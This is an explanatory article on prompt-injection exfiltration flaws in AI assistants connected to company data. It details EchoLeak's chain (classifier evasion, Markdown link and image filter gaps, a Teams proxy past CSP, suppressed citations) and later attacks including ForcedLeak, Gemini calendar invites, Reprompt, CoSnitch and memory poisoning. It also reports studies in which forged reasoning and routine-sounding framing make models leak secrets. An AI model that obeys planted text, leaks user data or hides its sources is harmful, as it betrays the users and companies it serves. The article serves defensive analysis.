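# Data-exfiltration flaws in AI assistants connected to company data: how they work, why they recur across vendors, and how to tell whether the cause is structural

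## How a connected assistant works, and how one email could make it leak

A connected assistant is an AI assistant that can read, and sometimes act on, data that a person or company keeps in other systems, such as mail, shared files, chats, calendars and customer records. Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise can all work this way. With this access, the assistant can answer questions about things a language model has no information on by itself, such as last Tuesday's meeting or the draft contract in a colleague's folder.

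These products share a security problem that their vendors have patched many times without eliminating it. An outsider plants instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email, and the assistant follows them and sends private data to a place the outsider controls. The last step is called exfiltration. Researchers have demonstrated the problem on one product after another.

These flaws may recur because the products share a design that keeps producing them, in which case patching one flaw leaves the cause of the next in place. The software may also just be new, its makers may have put convenience ahead of safety, or researchers may be finding more flaws because so many of them are looking. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing in some detail how such an attack works. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January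 2025 and made public that June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

### What happens when an employee asks a question

Copilot runs inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Suppose an employee asks it what delivery dates the company agreed with a supplier. According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the company's data for anything relevant, adds what it finds to the question, and sends both to the language model. It then runs checks on the model's answer, including security and privacy checks, and returns the answer to the app. Microsoft calls the searching and adding "grounding". The general term for the design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

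The search goes through Microsoft Graph, the common service through which Microsoft's programs reach a company's data. Graph covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to the discoverers' account of the flaw, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). A company can add more data with connectors, each of which gives the assistant access to one further system, such as a ticket tracker. According to Microsoft's *Index quota*, every record a connector brings in becomes an item that Copilot can cite in an answer, and each company has room for 50 million items at no extra charge.

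Copilot searches by meaning as well as by matching words. Microsoft's index turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks about time off, Copilot can then find a document headed "leave of absence", even though the two phrases share no words. Whoever writes a text therefore has some influence over which questions will retrieve it.

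Microsoft says Copilot can open only what the employee using it can open, so an employee without access to the payroll folder cannot reach it through Copilot. This protects a company against employees snooping on colleagues, but much less against outsiders, because a stranger's email arrives in the employee's own mailbox, which both the employee and Copilot are allowed to read.

The search results go into the context, which is all the text the model has to work with at that moment: Microsoft's standing instructions, the employee's question, the earlier conversation and the retrieved documents. The context can therefore contain both a stranger's email and a confidential board paper. For employees with a full Copilot licence, Copilot's access to work data is on by default, though they can switch it off.

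How the answer is displayed also matters. The model writes in Markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks, and the browser or app turns those marks into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, a browser has to request it from a server, which it does automatically.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, spent about three months analyzing Copilot, as the company's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), describes an attacker who has no account at the company and cannot query its Copilot, but can email an employee who occasionally uses Copilot for ordinary work.

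Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click a link, though the victim does have to use Copilot. In Ravia's account, the email stays in the mailbox until a question causes Copilot to retrieve it. Goldman's article describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, which makes it sound as if the theft began when the email arrived.

Nearly all the technical detail comes from Aim. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not rerun the attack, and Microsoft's published description is one sentence long. But Microsoft accepted the report, fixed the flaw and scored it as critical, which suggests that Aim's account is right in substance.

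The attacker's first problem is that nobody will ask Copilot about the attacker's email, so it has to come up in response to a question about something else. A short email occupies one point in an index of the kind described above, and only questions close to that point will retrieve it. Ravia's team wanted to occupy more points, a technique Ravia calls RAG spraying. They could have sent many emails, but they chose to send one long email that the index would split into chunks, each with its own point.

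The team also considered scattering the chunks by garbling a few characters in each copy of the text. A language model can still read a garbled copy, but the index may place it far from the original. They tested this on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the programs that turn text into vectors. On a scale where identical texts score 1, a text and its garbled copy could score as low as 0.7, which was lower than the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they used a cruder method. They divided the email into sections, headed each one as a complete guide to an ordinary office subject, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia does not give a success rate.

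The safeguard at this point was the company's mail filtering, which offered little protection because mail filters look for malware and this email contained only text. Copilot could use mail from any sender in its answers, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft defended against this kind of attack with a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions and stop them before they reach the model. Microsoft calls such attacks cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). They are more commonly called indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in content the assistant reads. Reddy and Gujral expect that the classifier would have caught a crude attempt, such as an email that addressed Copilot by name and told it to ignore its previous instructions. The researchers got past the classifier by wording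 their email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot.

Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of training data, since injections can come in any subject, tone or language and good collections of real ones are scarce. That is probably part of the cause. But office mail consists largely of people telling each other to do things, and the same sentence can be a fair request to a colleague and an attack on an assistant. More training data would help a classifier only where requests and attacks differ in wording. Ravia seems to acknowledge this too, calling detection inherently difficult, though not quite impossible.

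Once the email was in its context, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information from the rest of the context, including retrieved documents and earlier messages, and write it into a web address. In short, a model can act on text it was only supposed to read because it has no reliable way to tell whose words it is processing.

Copilot's permission system should have protected the data at this step, and it worked as designed. The model accessed only data the employee was allowed to see, but it used the employee's permissions to carry out someone else's request.

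Ravia calls this step "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. On this view, an email from outside the company should not be able to influence how the model uses data from inside it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary that borrows the title of Ravia's post, the programmer Simon Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a term. He thinks the root cause has always been that the context mixes everything together and the model cannot take account of where each piece came from.

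Ravia defends the term on practical grounds. Programmers used to speak of "buffer overflows" in general, and singling out one kind, the stack overflow, helped them build a specific protection against it. The two positions seem compatible. Willison describes the cause, and Ravia describes a symptom that a defender could look for, an outside text that refers to data beyond itself. The term's usefulness depends on whether anyone can build a reliable detector for that symptom.

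The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context, which was less than everything the employee could open. Ravia lists its contents as the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. Descriptions of EchoLeak as digging through internal files are a little imprecise, because in the published chain Copilot fetched the files in response to the employee's own questions. This limit may do little to restrict an attacker who can wait.

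The model had now found the secret, but its answer would appear only on the employee's screen. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. One way is to put the data in a link. When someone follows a link, the browser sends the whole address to the server, including any text added after the site's name, and the server can log it. If the address contains a secret, the server's owner receives it.

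Microsoft had foreseen this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the employee could click on them. But Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The usual form puts the address directly after the clickable words. A less common form puts a short label there and gives the address on a separate line, like a footnote. Copilot's filter caught the usual form but missed the footnote form and some variants of it. This was a programming oversight that a developer could have fixed by following the Markdown rules. It gave the researchers a working one-click attack, in which the employee would see an ordinary answer with an ordinary-looking link, and clicking the link would send the data to an outside site.

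They then removed the need for a click. Markdown's syntax for images is nearly the same as for links, and the filter had the same gap for both. Browsers fetch images automatically, so an image whose address contained the secret would leak it as soon as the answer appeared.

Here the attack ran into another barrier, Content Security Policy. W3C's standard *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) defines it as a way for a site's developers to control what a page may fetch or run. As web.dev's *Content security policy* explains, the site gives the browser a list of allowed addresses for each kind of resource, such as scripts or images, and the browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere. Copilot's page had such a list for images, and the attacker's server was not on it, so the browser would not make the request.

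But the allow-list, which Ravia prints, has about thirty distinct entries, and many of them cover every address under some Microsoft domain. So the researchers looked for a permitted service that would pass a request along. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, had a function for embedding outside content that would fetch any address it received, but this worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a similar function in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. In the finished attack, the browser requested an "image" from Teams, which was on the allow-list, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

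Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning one that sends the browser on to another site. Ravia writes that a browser expecting an image would not have followed a redirect, and suggests that Teams fetched the outside address itself. That would be worse for a defender, because the browser contacted only Microsoft and so did not break the policy.

Copilot also normally shows which documents an answer draws on, which might have given the employee a clue afterwards. The researchers prevented this by adding a line to the email asking the recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and the model left the email out. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image and no mention of the email.

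### What Microsoft did, and what the record shows

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft's Security Response Center soon after finding it. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems around the flaw in May, and took about five months in all, which Gruss considered very slow for this kind of flaw. By the same account, part of the delay came from how new the problem was, because it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral say the fix was completed in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

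The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The catalogue developed around software that customers have to update themselves. Microsoft published this entry purely for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The copy in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and released the entry on 11 June, the day Aim made the flaw public.

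Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards institute NIST, which scores such entries independently, gave it 7.5. Both judged that the attack works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs no account and no action by the victim, and seriously exposes confidential data. Microsoft also counted a slight loss of data integrity, which NIST left out. They also differed on what the scoring system calls scope, which is whether a flaw in one component does harm beyond that component's own security boundary. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did, but NIST disagreed. Their difference on scope shows that even professional scorers do not yet agree on where the boundary lies in a product like this one.

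A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed the company to deal with the issue before it affected any customers, and Aim said it knew of no victims. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the state of exploitation as "none". These accounts depend heavily on Microsoft's word, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the company is in the best position to look for traces. There is no particular reason to doubt it, because the attack took specialists months to build and they reported it to Microsoft. EchoLeak is best treated as a demonstration of what someone could have done. Microsoft has since published another Copilot entry under the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

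The case has evidence of both bad engineering and bad design. A filter that catches one link format but misses another is bad engineering, and so is an allow-list that includes a service that will fetch any address on request. Vendors have long been fixing bugs like these on ordinary websites. Gruss nonetheless blames the design, because agents process "trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'". Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the problem being large and general. But the ordinary bugs mattered only because the model had already followed a stranger's instructions, and no bug report covers that behavior.

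### Entry, obedience, reach, exit

It helps to cut the attack into four stages, because other attacks on other products divide in the same places.

Entry is how an outsider's text gets into the assistant's context. In EchoLeak, the text came in an email, padded so that many different questions would retrieve it. Obedience means that the model acts on that text as if the user had asked it to. Reach is the private data the model can draw on when it does so. For Copilot, this was the data already in its context and whatever else the employee's questions might bring in. Exit is any action by the assistant, or by the software that displays its output, that can carry data to an outsider. In EchoLeak, this was an image request that passed through Teams.

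An attacker needs all four stages, so a defender can in principle stop the attack by breaking just one. A vendor can therefore truthfully announce that it has fixed an attack while the other three stages remain unchanged.

Different parties control different stages. The company that uses the assistant largely determines entry and reach when it chooses what to connect. Obedience is a property of the language model, which may come from another firm. Ravia, for example, describes Copilot as running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Exit depends mostly on ordinary application code written by the assistant's vendor. If the same failure appears in products that share no application code, the code is probably not the cause. If the failures cluster at exits that a careful web developer would have closed, the design is less to blame. EchoLeak is a single case, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

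### Where the ideas came from

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection and described most of the chain behind EchoLeak two years earlier. Greshake and colleagues argued that feeding retrieved material to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can control the application remotely by writing text it is likely to retrieve. They listed ways to deliver that text, including web pages that a search would turn up and emails sent straight to the victim. They also warned of an attack on a personal assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send messages. They mentioned Microsoft 365 Copilot, then brand new, as a product starting to process messages automatically.

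The researchers tested the idea on three kinds of target. The first was a set of mock applications built on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email, an address book and memory, all supplied with prepared content. In one trial, the model read a planted email and forwarded it to the people in the user's address book, so the instructions spread like a computer worm. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's real search assistant. The researchers hid instructions in a part of a web page that human readers do not see, then opened the page in a browser where Bing Chat could read it. The assistant chatted with a researcher playing a journalist, drew out a name, and offered a link whose address contained that name. The planted text had told it to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but had not specified how. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Instructions planted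 in a code comment could steer its suggestions, though much less effectively in larger programs.

These demonstrations show that the attacks could work but give little idea of how often. The Bing Chat attack also required the victim to volunteer the information and then click. EchoLeak required neither step, and it worked against a product whose maker had already built several defences against this kind of attack.

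The problem of a program misusing its authority on someone else's behalf is much older. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from a company that sold computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for it to write debugging notes into. The compiler also had special permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler, which had permission, wrote over it.

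Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to keep them apart. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for the user's purpose because it had no way to detect that it should not. Hardy found all the obvious repairs unsatisfactory. The compiler could check for that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more might be added later. Hardy favoured a different design, in which each request to a program comes with a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would then write the debugging notes using only the user's permission.

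Copilot fits the description well because it acts with the employee's authority, and in EchoLeak it used that authority for a stranger. But it is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler always had two separate requests, one from the user and one built into its own code, so a redesign could attach the right permission to each. A language model receives everyone's requests in one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that engineers can cure the classic confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" and the best they can do is limit the damage. This conclusion applies to the models of late 2025, when David C wrote, and is more an argument than a proof.

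Five days after Aim published EchoLeak, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offered a simpler way to spot systems at risk, based on three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some ability to communicate with the outside world. An assistant with all three is open to data theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and later including Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and xAI's Grok. So Reddy and Gujral go too far when they describe prompt injection before EchoLeak as largely theoretical. Ravia's claim to novelty is narrower and easier to defend: earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious material or could extract only tightly limited data.

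The three ingredients correspond to reach, entry and exit. Obedience isn't on the list because Willison takes it for granted. Willison argues that vendors can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but nobody knows how to prevent it every time, and that a protection that stops 95 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of web security, where an attacker can keep trying. Anyone who accepts that has to remove reach, entry or exit. In an office assistant, the first two are hard to remove, because the product is meant to read private files and anyone can send the user an email.

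## Why each connector adds both a way in and something to steal

A company mailbox holds contracts, passwords and letters from lawyers, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it. Connecting it to an assistant therefore gives an attacker both a way in and data to steal. Most other connectors do the same. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reviews nine common connectors in its guide *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*. For each one, the guide lists both sensitive data and untrusted text that the connector can bring in. A calendar holds attendee lists and attached documents, and it accepts event titles from outside invitations. A code repository holds proprietary code, sometimes with passwords left in it, and it accepts comments from outside contributors.

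Connectors can also be riskier together than apart. PromptArmor describes an assistant that can read a company's internal articles in Confluence and can read and answer customers' support tickets in Zendesk. A customer files a ticket containing planted instructions, and the assistant follows them by looking up a confidential article and posting it as the reply. An administrator who considered the Confluence connector by itself might see no danger, since it only fetches pages colleagues wrote.

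### Who can write to the assistant

Some ways in are open to anyone. EchoLeak used email, and public web forms work just as well. Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that puts a form on a company's website. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that outsiders such as conference attendees can leave their details there. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that work with those customer records.

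In 2025 the security firm Noma planted instructions in the form's description field, an attack it named ForcedLeak. The field holds up to 42,000 characters (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, 2025), enough for several thousand words. When an employee made a routine request for Agentforce to process the incoming leads, it also followed the planted instructions, searching the customer database and putting what it found into the address of an image (The Hacker News, 2025). That address was on a domain still on Salesforce's allow-list, although the domain's registration had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

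Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back the domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. It could hardly close the lead form to strangers, because the form exists to collect text from them. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) described another attack on Agentforce through a public lead form, in which the data left by email. It also describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, CVE-2026-21520, in which the attacker's text came in through a SharePoint form.

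Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of it and that such flaws are "endemic to RAG-based agents". But he attributed them to developers' poor understanding of dependencies and of the need for guardrails, which sounds more like immature engineering than an unfixable flaw.

Outsiders can send calendar invitations almost as freely as email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through invitations, emails and shared documents. They needed only the victim's email address for the invitation attacks, and they put their instructions in a meeting's title. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and Gemini fetched the titles.

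Gemini had a safeguard that might have contained the damage. A coordinating model receives the user's request and assigns tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the phone's apps. Each agent has a separate context, and only the coordinator can start another agent, so a planted title that stayed inside the calendar agent could not have opened the phone's browser. But the calendar agent has to send the titles to the coordinator to answer the user's question, so the coordinator received the planted text too.

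The researchers had worded that text to make the coordinator wait until the user typed "thanks" and then open a web address. In one demonstration, the address contained the titles of six of the victim's meetings. Other invitations made Gemini open the windows or switch on the boiler in a connected home. So text that enters through one connector can make the assistant use tools that belong to others.

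Nassi and colleagues tested the attacks on their own accounts and filmed the results, but they give no success rates. They rate 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a checklist of factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. Their estimate that better defences would greatly reduce the risk is based on the same checklist. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that a question about the calendar may not trigger the planted text. Google responded with more confirmation requests, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its live products.

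Users can narrow this way in by setting Google Calendar to show invitations only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email, instead of from everyone. The known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues think this discourages people from choosing it.

Shared documents, pages that guests can edit, and chat channels shared by two companies are open mainly to partners, so an attacker first has to become a partner or take over a partner's account. Employees also bring in outside text themselves. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for Confluence and for Jira, its ticket tracker. The victim uploads a guide to organising work tickets, the sort of file people find online, and the file contains hidden instructions.

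A link can deliver a request directly, because many assistants accept web addresses that contain a question and put it in the chat box when the page opens. *Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, and Copilot ran the attacker's request in the victim's logged-in session as if the victim had typed it.

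In the Reprompt attack, Varonis researchers got around a safeguard that stripped sensitive data from the addresses of web pages Copilot fetched. The safeguard covered only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server then sent Copilot new instructions after each answer, and Copilot sent back the user's location and a summary of the last conversation, among other things. Reprompt needed no connectors and did not affect the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also covers SearchLeak, a one-click attack that did work on the enterprise product.

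Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows what connectors add to an attack of this kind. An ordinary link only filled in the chat box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers kept asking Copilot why a link could not run a request by itself, and one of its answers included an undocumented addition to the link's address. When they tried it, the request ran as soon as the page loaded.

If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar or OneDrive, the request could make Copilot search those too. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers got data out by having Copilot summarise a web page whose address included the stolen text. CoSnitch could therefore take the contents of the mailbox, whereas Reprompt could take what Copilot already knew about its user.

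Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Microsoft listed it as CVE-2026-24301 with a severity of 8.8 and fixed it on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Varonis describes CoSnitch as taking data from enterprises, but the flaw was in the consumer product, so that would mostly apply to employees who had connected work accounts to a personal assistant.

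Attacks through links are weaker evidence of a structural cause than attacks through emails and forms. A request planted in a link reaches the model through the same channel as the user's own requests, so even a model that followed only its user's instructions would follow it. The fault is in the page, which submits a request the user never made. Web developers have long known a similar bug, cross-site request forgery, and one standard remedy for it is to require a deliberate act from the user.

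Even so, the weakness recurs across vendors. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Rovo that used the same kind of link. The flaw has since been fixed, and Varonis credits other firms with earlier research on such links in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Several vendors offered these links for convenience and left the same weakness in them. A flaw can therefore appear in many products and still be fixable by ordinary means.

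### What the assistant can reach

Microsoft promises that Copilot respects each user's existing permissions, and Atlassian promises the same for Rovo's connectors on its Atlassian Community site. There is no sign that either company's permission checks failed in these attacks. As in EchoLeak, the assistant used the victim's access for the attacker's purpose. Varonis says that neither Gmail nor the sign-in system was at fault in CoSnitch, because Copilot read mail that the user had authorised it to read.

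What an attacker can steal depends on what the employee can open, which is often more than the job requires. For example, someone shares a folder with the whole company to save time, then forgets about it. Few colleagues would have come across the folder before assistants, but an assistant that searches by meaning can find it in seconds. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot is working as designed and exposing years of neglected permissions. The article is about colleagues seeing too much, but the same permissions also help an outsider who controls one employee's assistant.

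Many assistants keep a memory of notes about the user from one conversation to the next. These notes are private data worth stealing, and they can also store an attacker's instructions. In another part of the CoSnitch research by Varonis, the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden text, and Copilot saved the attacker's words to its memory while returning a normal-looking summary. The saved text then influenced later conversations without the victim having to visit the page again, even after a password change. Varonis calls this permanent, which is a little strong because users can delete the entry in their settings, though few people check there.

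A connector that can only read can still put data at risk, though administrators may assume it is safe. PromptArmor points out that even a search sends the search terms to whoever runs the service, so an assistant that searches for a secret discloses it even if the search returns nothing. A connector that reads mail may also download attachments for the model to process, including files that carry malware. More simply, a read-only connector can give an attacker a way in and access to data, which can then leave through another part of the product, as in CoSnitch, where the Gmail connector only had to read.

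### Counting the routes

The number of possible attack routes can grow quickly as connectors are added. Suppose an assistant has *a* sources that outsiders can write to, *b* sources of private data and *c* exits, where the same source may count in more than one group. An attack needs one of each, so there are at most *a* × *b* × *c* routes. A hypothetical assistant with three outsider-writable sources, five private ones and two exits would have at most 3 × 5 × 2 = 30.

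This is an upper bound, because some planted text will never come up in a search, some private sources will never be in use at the same time as the planted text, and the vendor may have blocked certain combinations.

The company then connects one more system, which both holds private data and accepts text from outsiders. The number of routes rises by 18, to 4 × 6 × 2 = 48. A system that only held private data would have added 6 routes, and one that only accepted outside text would have added 10. In the remaining 2 routes, an outsider uses text in the new system to steal data from that same system.

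A calendar can also supply the exit. In a later attack on Gemini, the security firm Miggo planted text in the description of a calendar invitation (SecurityWeek, *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*). When the user asked about the day's schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings and wrote the summary into a new event (Android Authority, *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare*, 2026). If the new system in the example also adds an exit, the count becomes 4 × 6 × 3 = 72.

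If the assistant has no way to send data out, an attacker has no path for stealing it, however many systems the company connects. Willison considers these exits generally easier to remove than entries or private data.

The number of routes is a poor measure of risk, though. Closing one of the two original exits would halve the routes from 30 to 15, but an attacker needs only one that works. Routes also differ in the sensitivity of the data they reach, so one to the finance director's mailbox matters more than a dozen to the lunch menu.

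### Can administrators fix this by connecting less?

Because every connector adds routes, it helps to connect fewer systems and tidy permissions. Varonis advises Atlassian's customers to disconnect integrations they don't use and to keep legal, personnel and finance data away from Rovo altogether. Microsoft recommends giving employees "just enough access" and says Copilot cannot reach some encrypted documents unless the user has them open. ChatGPT's business administrators can limit an app to reading, and Claude's can require approval for a particular tool or block it, according to PromptArmor. An attacker cannot use the assistant to steal from a system it cannot reach, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

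But administrators can switch off only what the vendor lets them. According to an answer on Atlassian Community, which may be out of date, connecting Google Drive or SharePoint gives Rovo access to the entire store, with no way to select folders. Microsoft told administrators that Copilot would start drawing on private communities and private events. This feature is on by default, and administrators cannot turn it off. Varonis found that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo.

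A setting may also disable less than its label suggests. PromptArmor repeated its Rovo attack with web search disabled for the whole organisation, and Rovo still sent Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an outside server without asking for approval. The setting had not disabled the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report, but the flaw was still open when PromptArmor published on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that PromptArmor is the only source for the bypass, and that of the two routes into Rovo, only the one Varonis found is confirmed closed. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its claim is specific enough for Atlassian or any customer to check.

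Nassi and colleagues encourage users to limit permissions but object to relying on this remedy, arguing that most people are not security experts and that good security should make a function safe to use instead of switching it off. ForcedLeak supports their argument. The employee was entitled to see the customer records and the agent had to read the form to do its job, so the attack would have worked even if permissions had been limited to what the work required.

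## Why the model obeys text it was only asked to read

Products differ in how an attacker's text gets in, what data the assistant can reach, and how that data can get out. They differ less in how the model comes to obey the text, because every connected assistant relies on a language model and these models all take in text in the same way. If any part of the problem is structural, it is most likely this one.

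### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The assistant's software gives the model its whole context as one long sequence of tokens, with role markers showing which parts come from the vendor, the user, or a tool such as a mail search. Vendors intend the model to rank their instructions above the user's and to use text from tools only as information, without following any instructions in it.

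*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers back to a formatting trick. Early models continued whatever text they received, so "What is 1+1?" might lead to "What is 2+2?". Users got answers by formatting the text as a dialogue, with labels for the question and the reply. Vendors later replaced those labels with formal markers that their own software inserts, and came to rely on them for security. But to the model, a marker is only more input. No code stops the words after a "tool" marker from steering the model as a user's words would. The model has learned from examples that such text usually calls for a different response, but it can fail to apply what it learned.

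A database can enforce a barrier between commands and data. A program looking up a customer can send the database a command with a blank in it and send the customer's name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so if someone enters a command as their name, the database only searches for a customer with that name. This works even if nobody recognises the name as malicious. A language model has no equivalent barrier between its instructions and the text it reads. It has to process an email's meaning to summarise it, and it uses the same process to pick up instructions.

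### Telling sources apart by how they sound

In a March 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues asked how models identify the source of a text if the markers aren't decisive. They hypothesized that models rely largely on style, so planted text that sounds like the user gets the user's authority. They call this role confusion.

In ordinary conversations, a user's words both carry the user marker and sound like a user, so those conversations can't be used to test this. The researchers instead took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in five different role markers in turn. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity to identify which marker was used. Because the words were identical each time, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on that activity.

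The researchers then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, in which the model had also written out its reasoning. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned an average probability of 85 per cent that this text was reasoning. The average was 83 per cent with every marker removed, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was relabelled as the user's words. The style of the text was therefore enough to produce the internal signal that the probe had learned from markers.

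The test most similar to a connected assistant used 200 real conversations and four models. The researchers took text written by users and relabelled it as tool output, which is where an instruction hidden in an email would appear. The probe still rated the text 76 to 88 per cent likely to be the user's.

This internal signal also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a secret file. The researchers surrounded the same command with 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. The attack worked in 2 per cent of attempts where the probe scored the command as least like a user's words, and in 70 per cent where it scored the command as most like them.

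Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and then act on it. In another experiment, the researchers added imitations of this reasoning to planted commands. The commands alone succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model except one small one, where the rate was 26 per cent. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70 per cent. In a chat version of the attack, absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. But when the researchers rewrote the forgery in a different style, keeping the same argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

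Ye and colleagues call the cause structural. Their evidence is strong for the four models they probed, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters and internals that outsiders can inspect, but weaker for the largest commercial models. A model might also record the true marker in a form that a simple probe misses. The plain commands mostly failed, so a model that confuses roles can still resist many crude attacks. Ye and colleagues attribute these failures to models memorising what known attacks look like, which fits with how easily a change of style made the attacks work again.

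### The same leak, worded as routine

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, studied the problem from outside the model. They gave an agent a secret, told it to send that secret only to one trusted address, and asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the secret elsewhere. The secret was fake, and the tools only recorded what the model tried to do. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page and did not leak it after reading a clean one.

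OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten kinds of openly worded attack, while five other models leaked in 10 to 26 per cent of theirs. The researchers then reworded the leak as a routine step, for instance by presenting the secret as a checksum or a configuration value, or by giving the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted one. gpt-4o leaked in 40 per cent of trials across all the new wordings, and in every trial of the two strongest. Four of the other five models also leaked much more often. The fifth, a small model from Mistral, had already leaked in 26 per cent of trials, and its rate hardly changed.

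Instructing gpt-4o to keep the secret did very little to stop the reworded attacks. When Rahman and Kim deleted that instruction, the leak rate on those attacks rose only from 32 to 38 per cent, which is within the noise between runs. Calling the secret a credential, such as a password or key, did protect it. In follow-up tests, gpt-4o never leaked the secret when the page described it that way.

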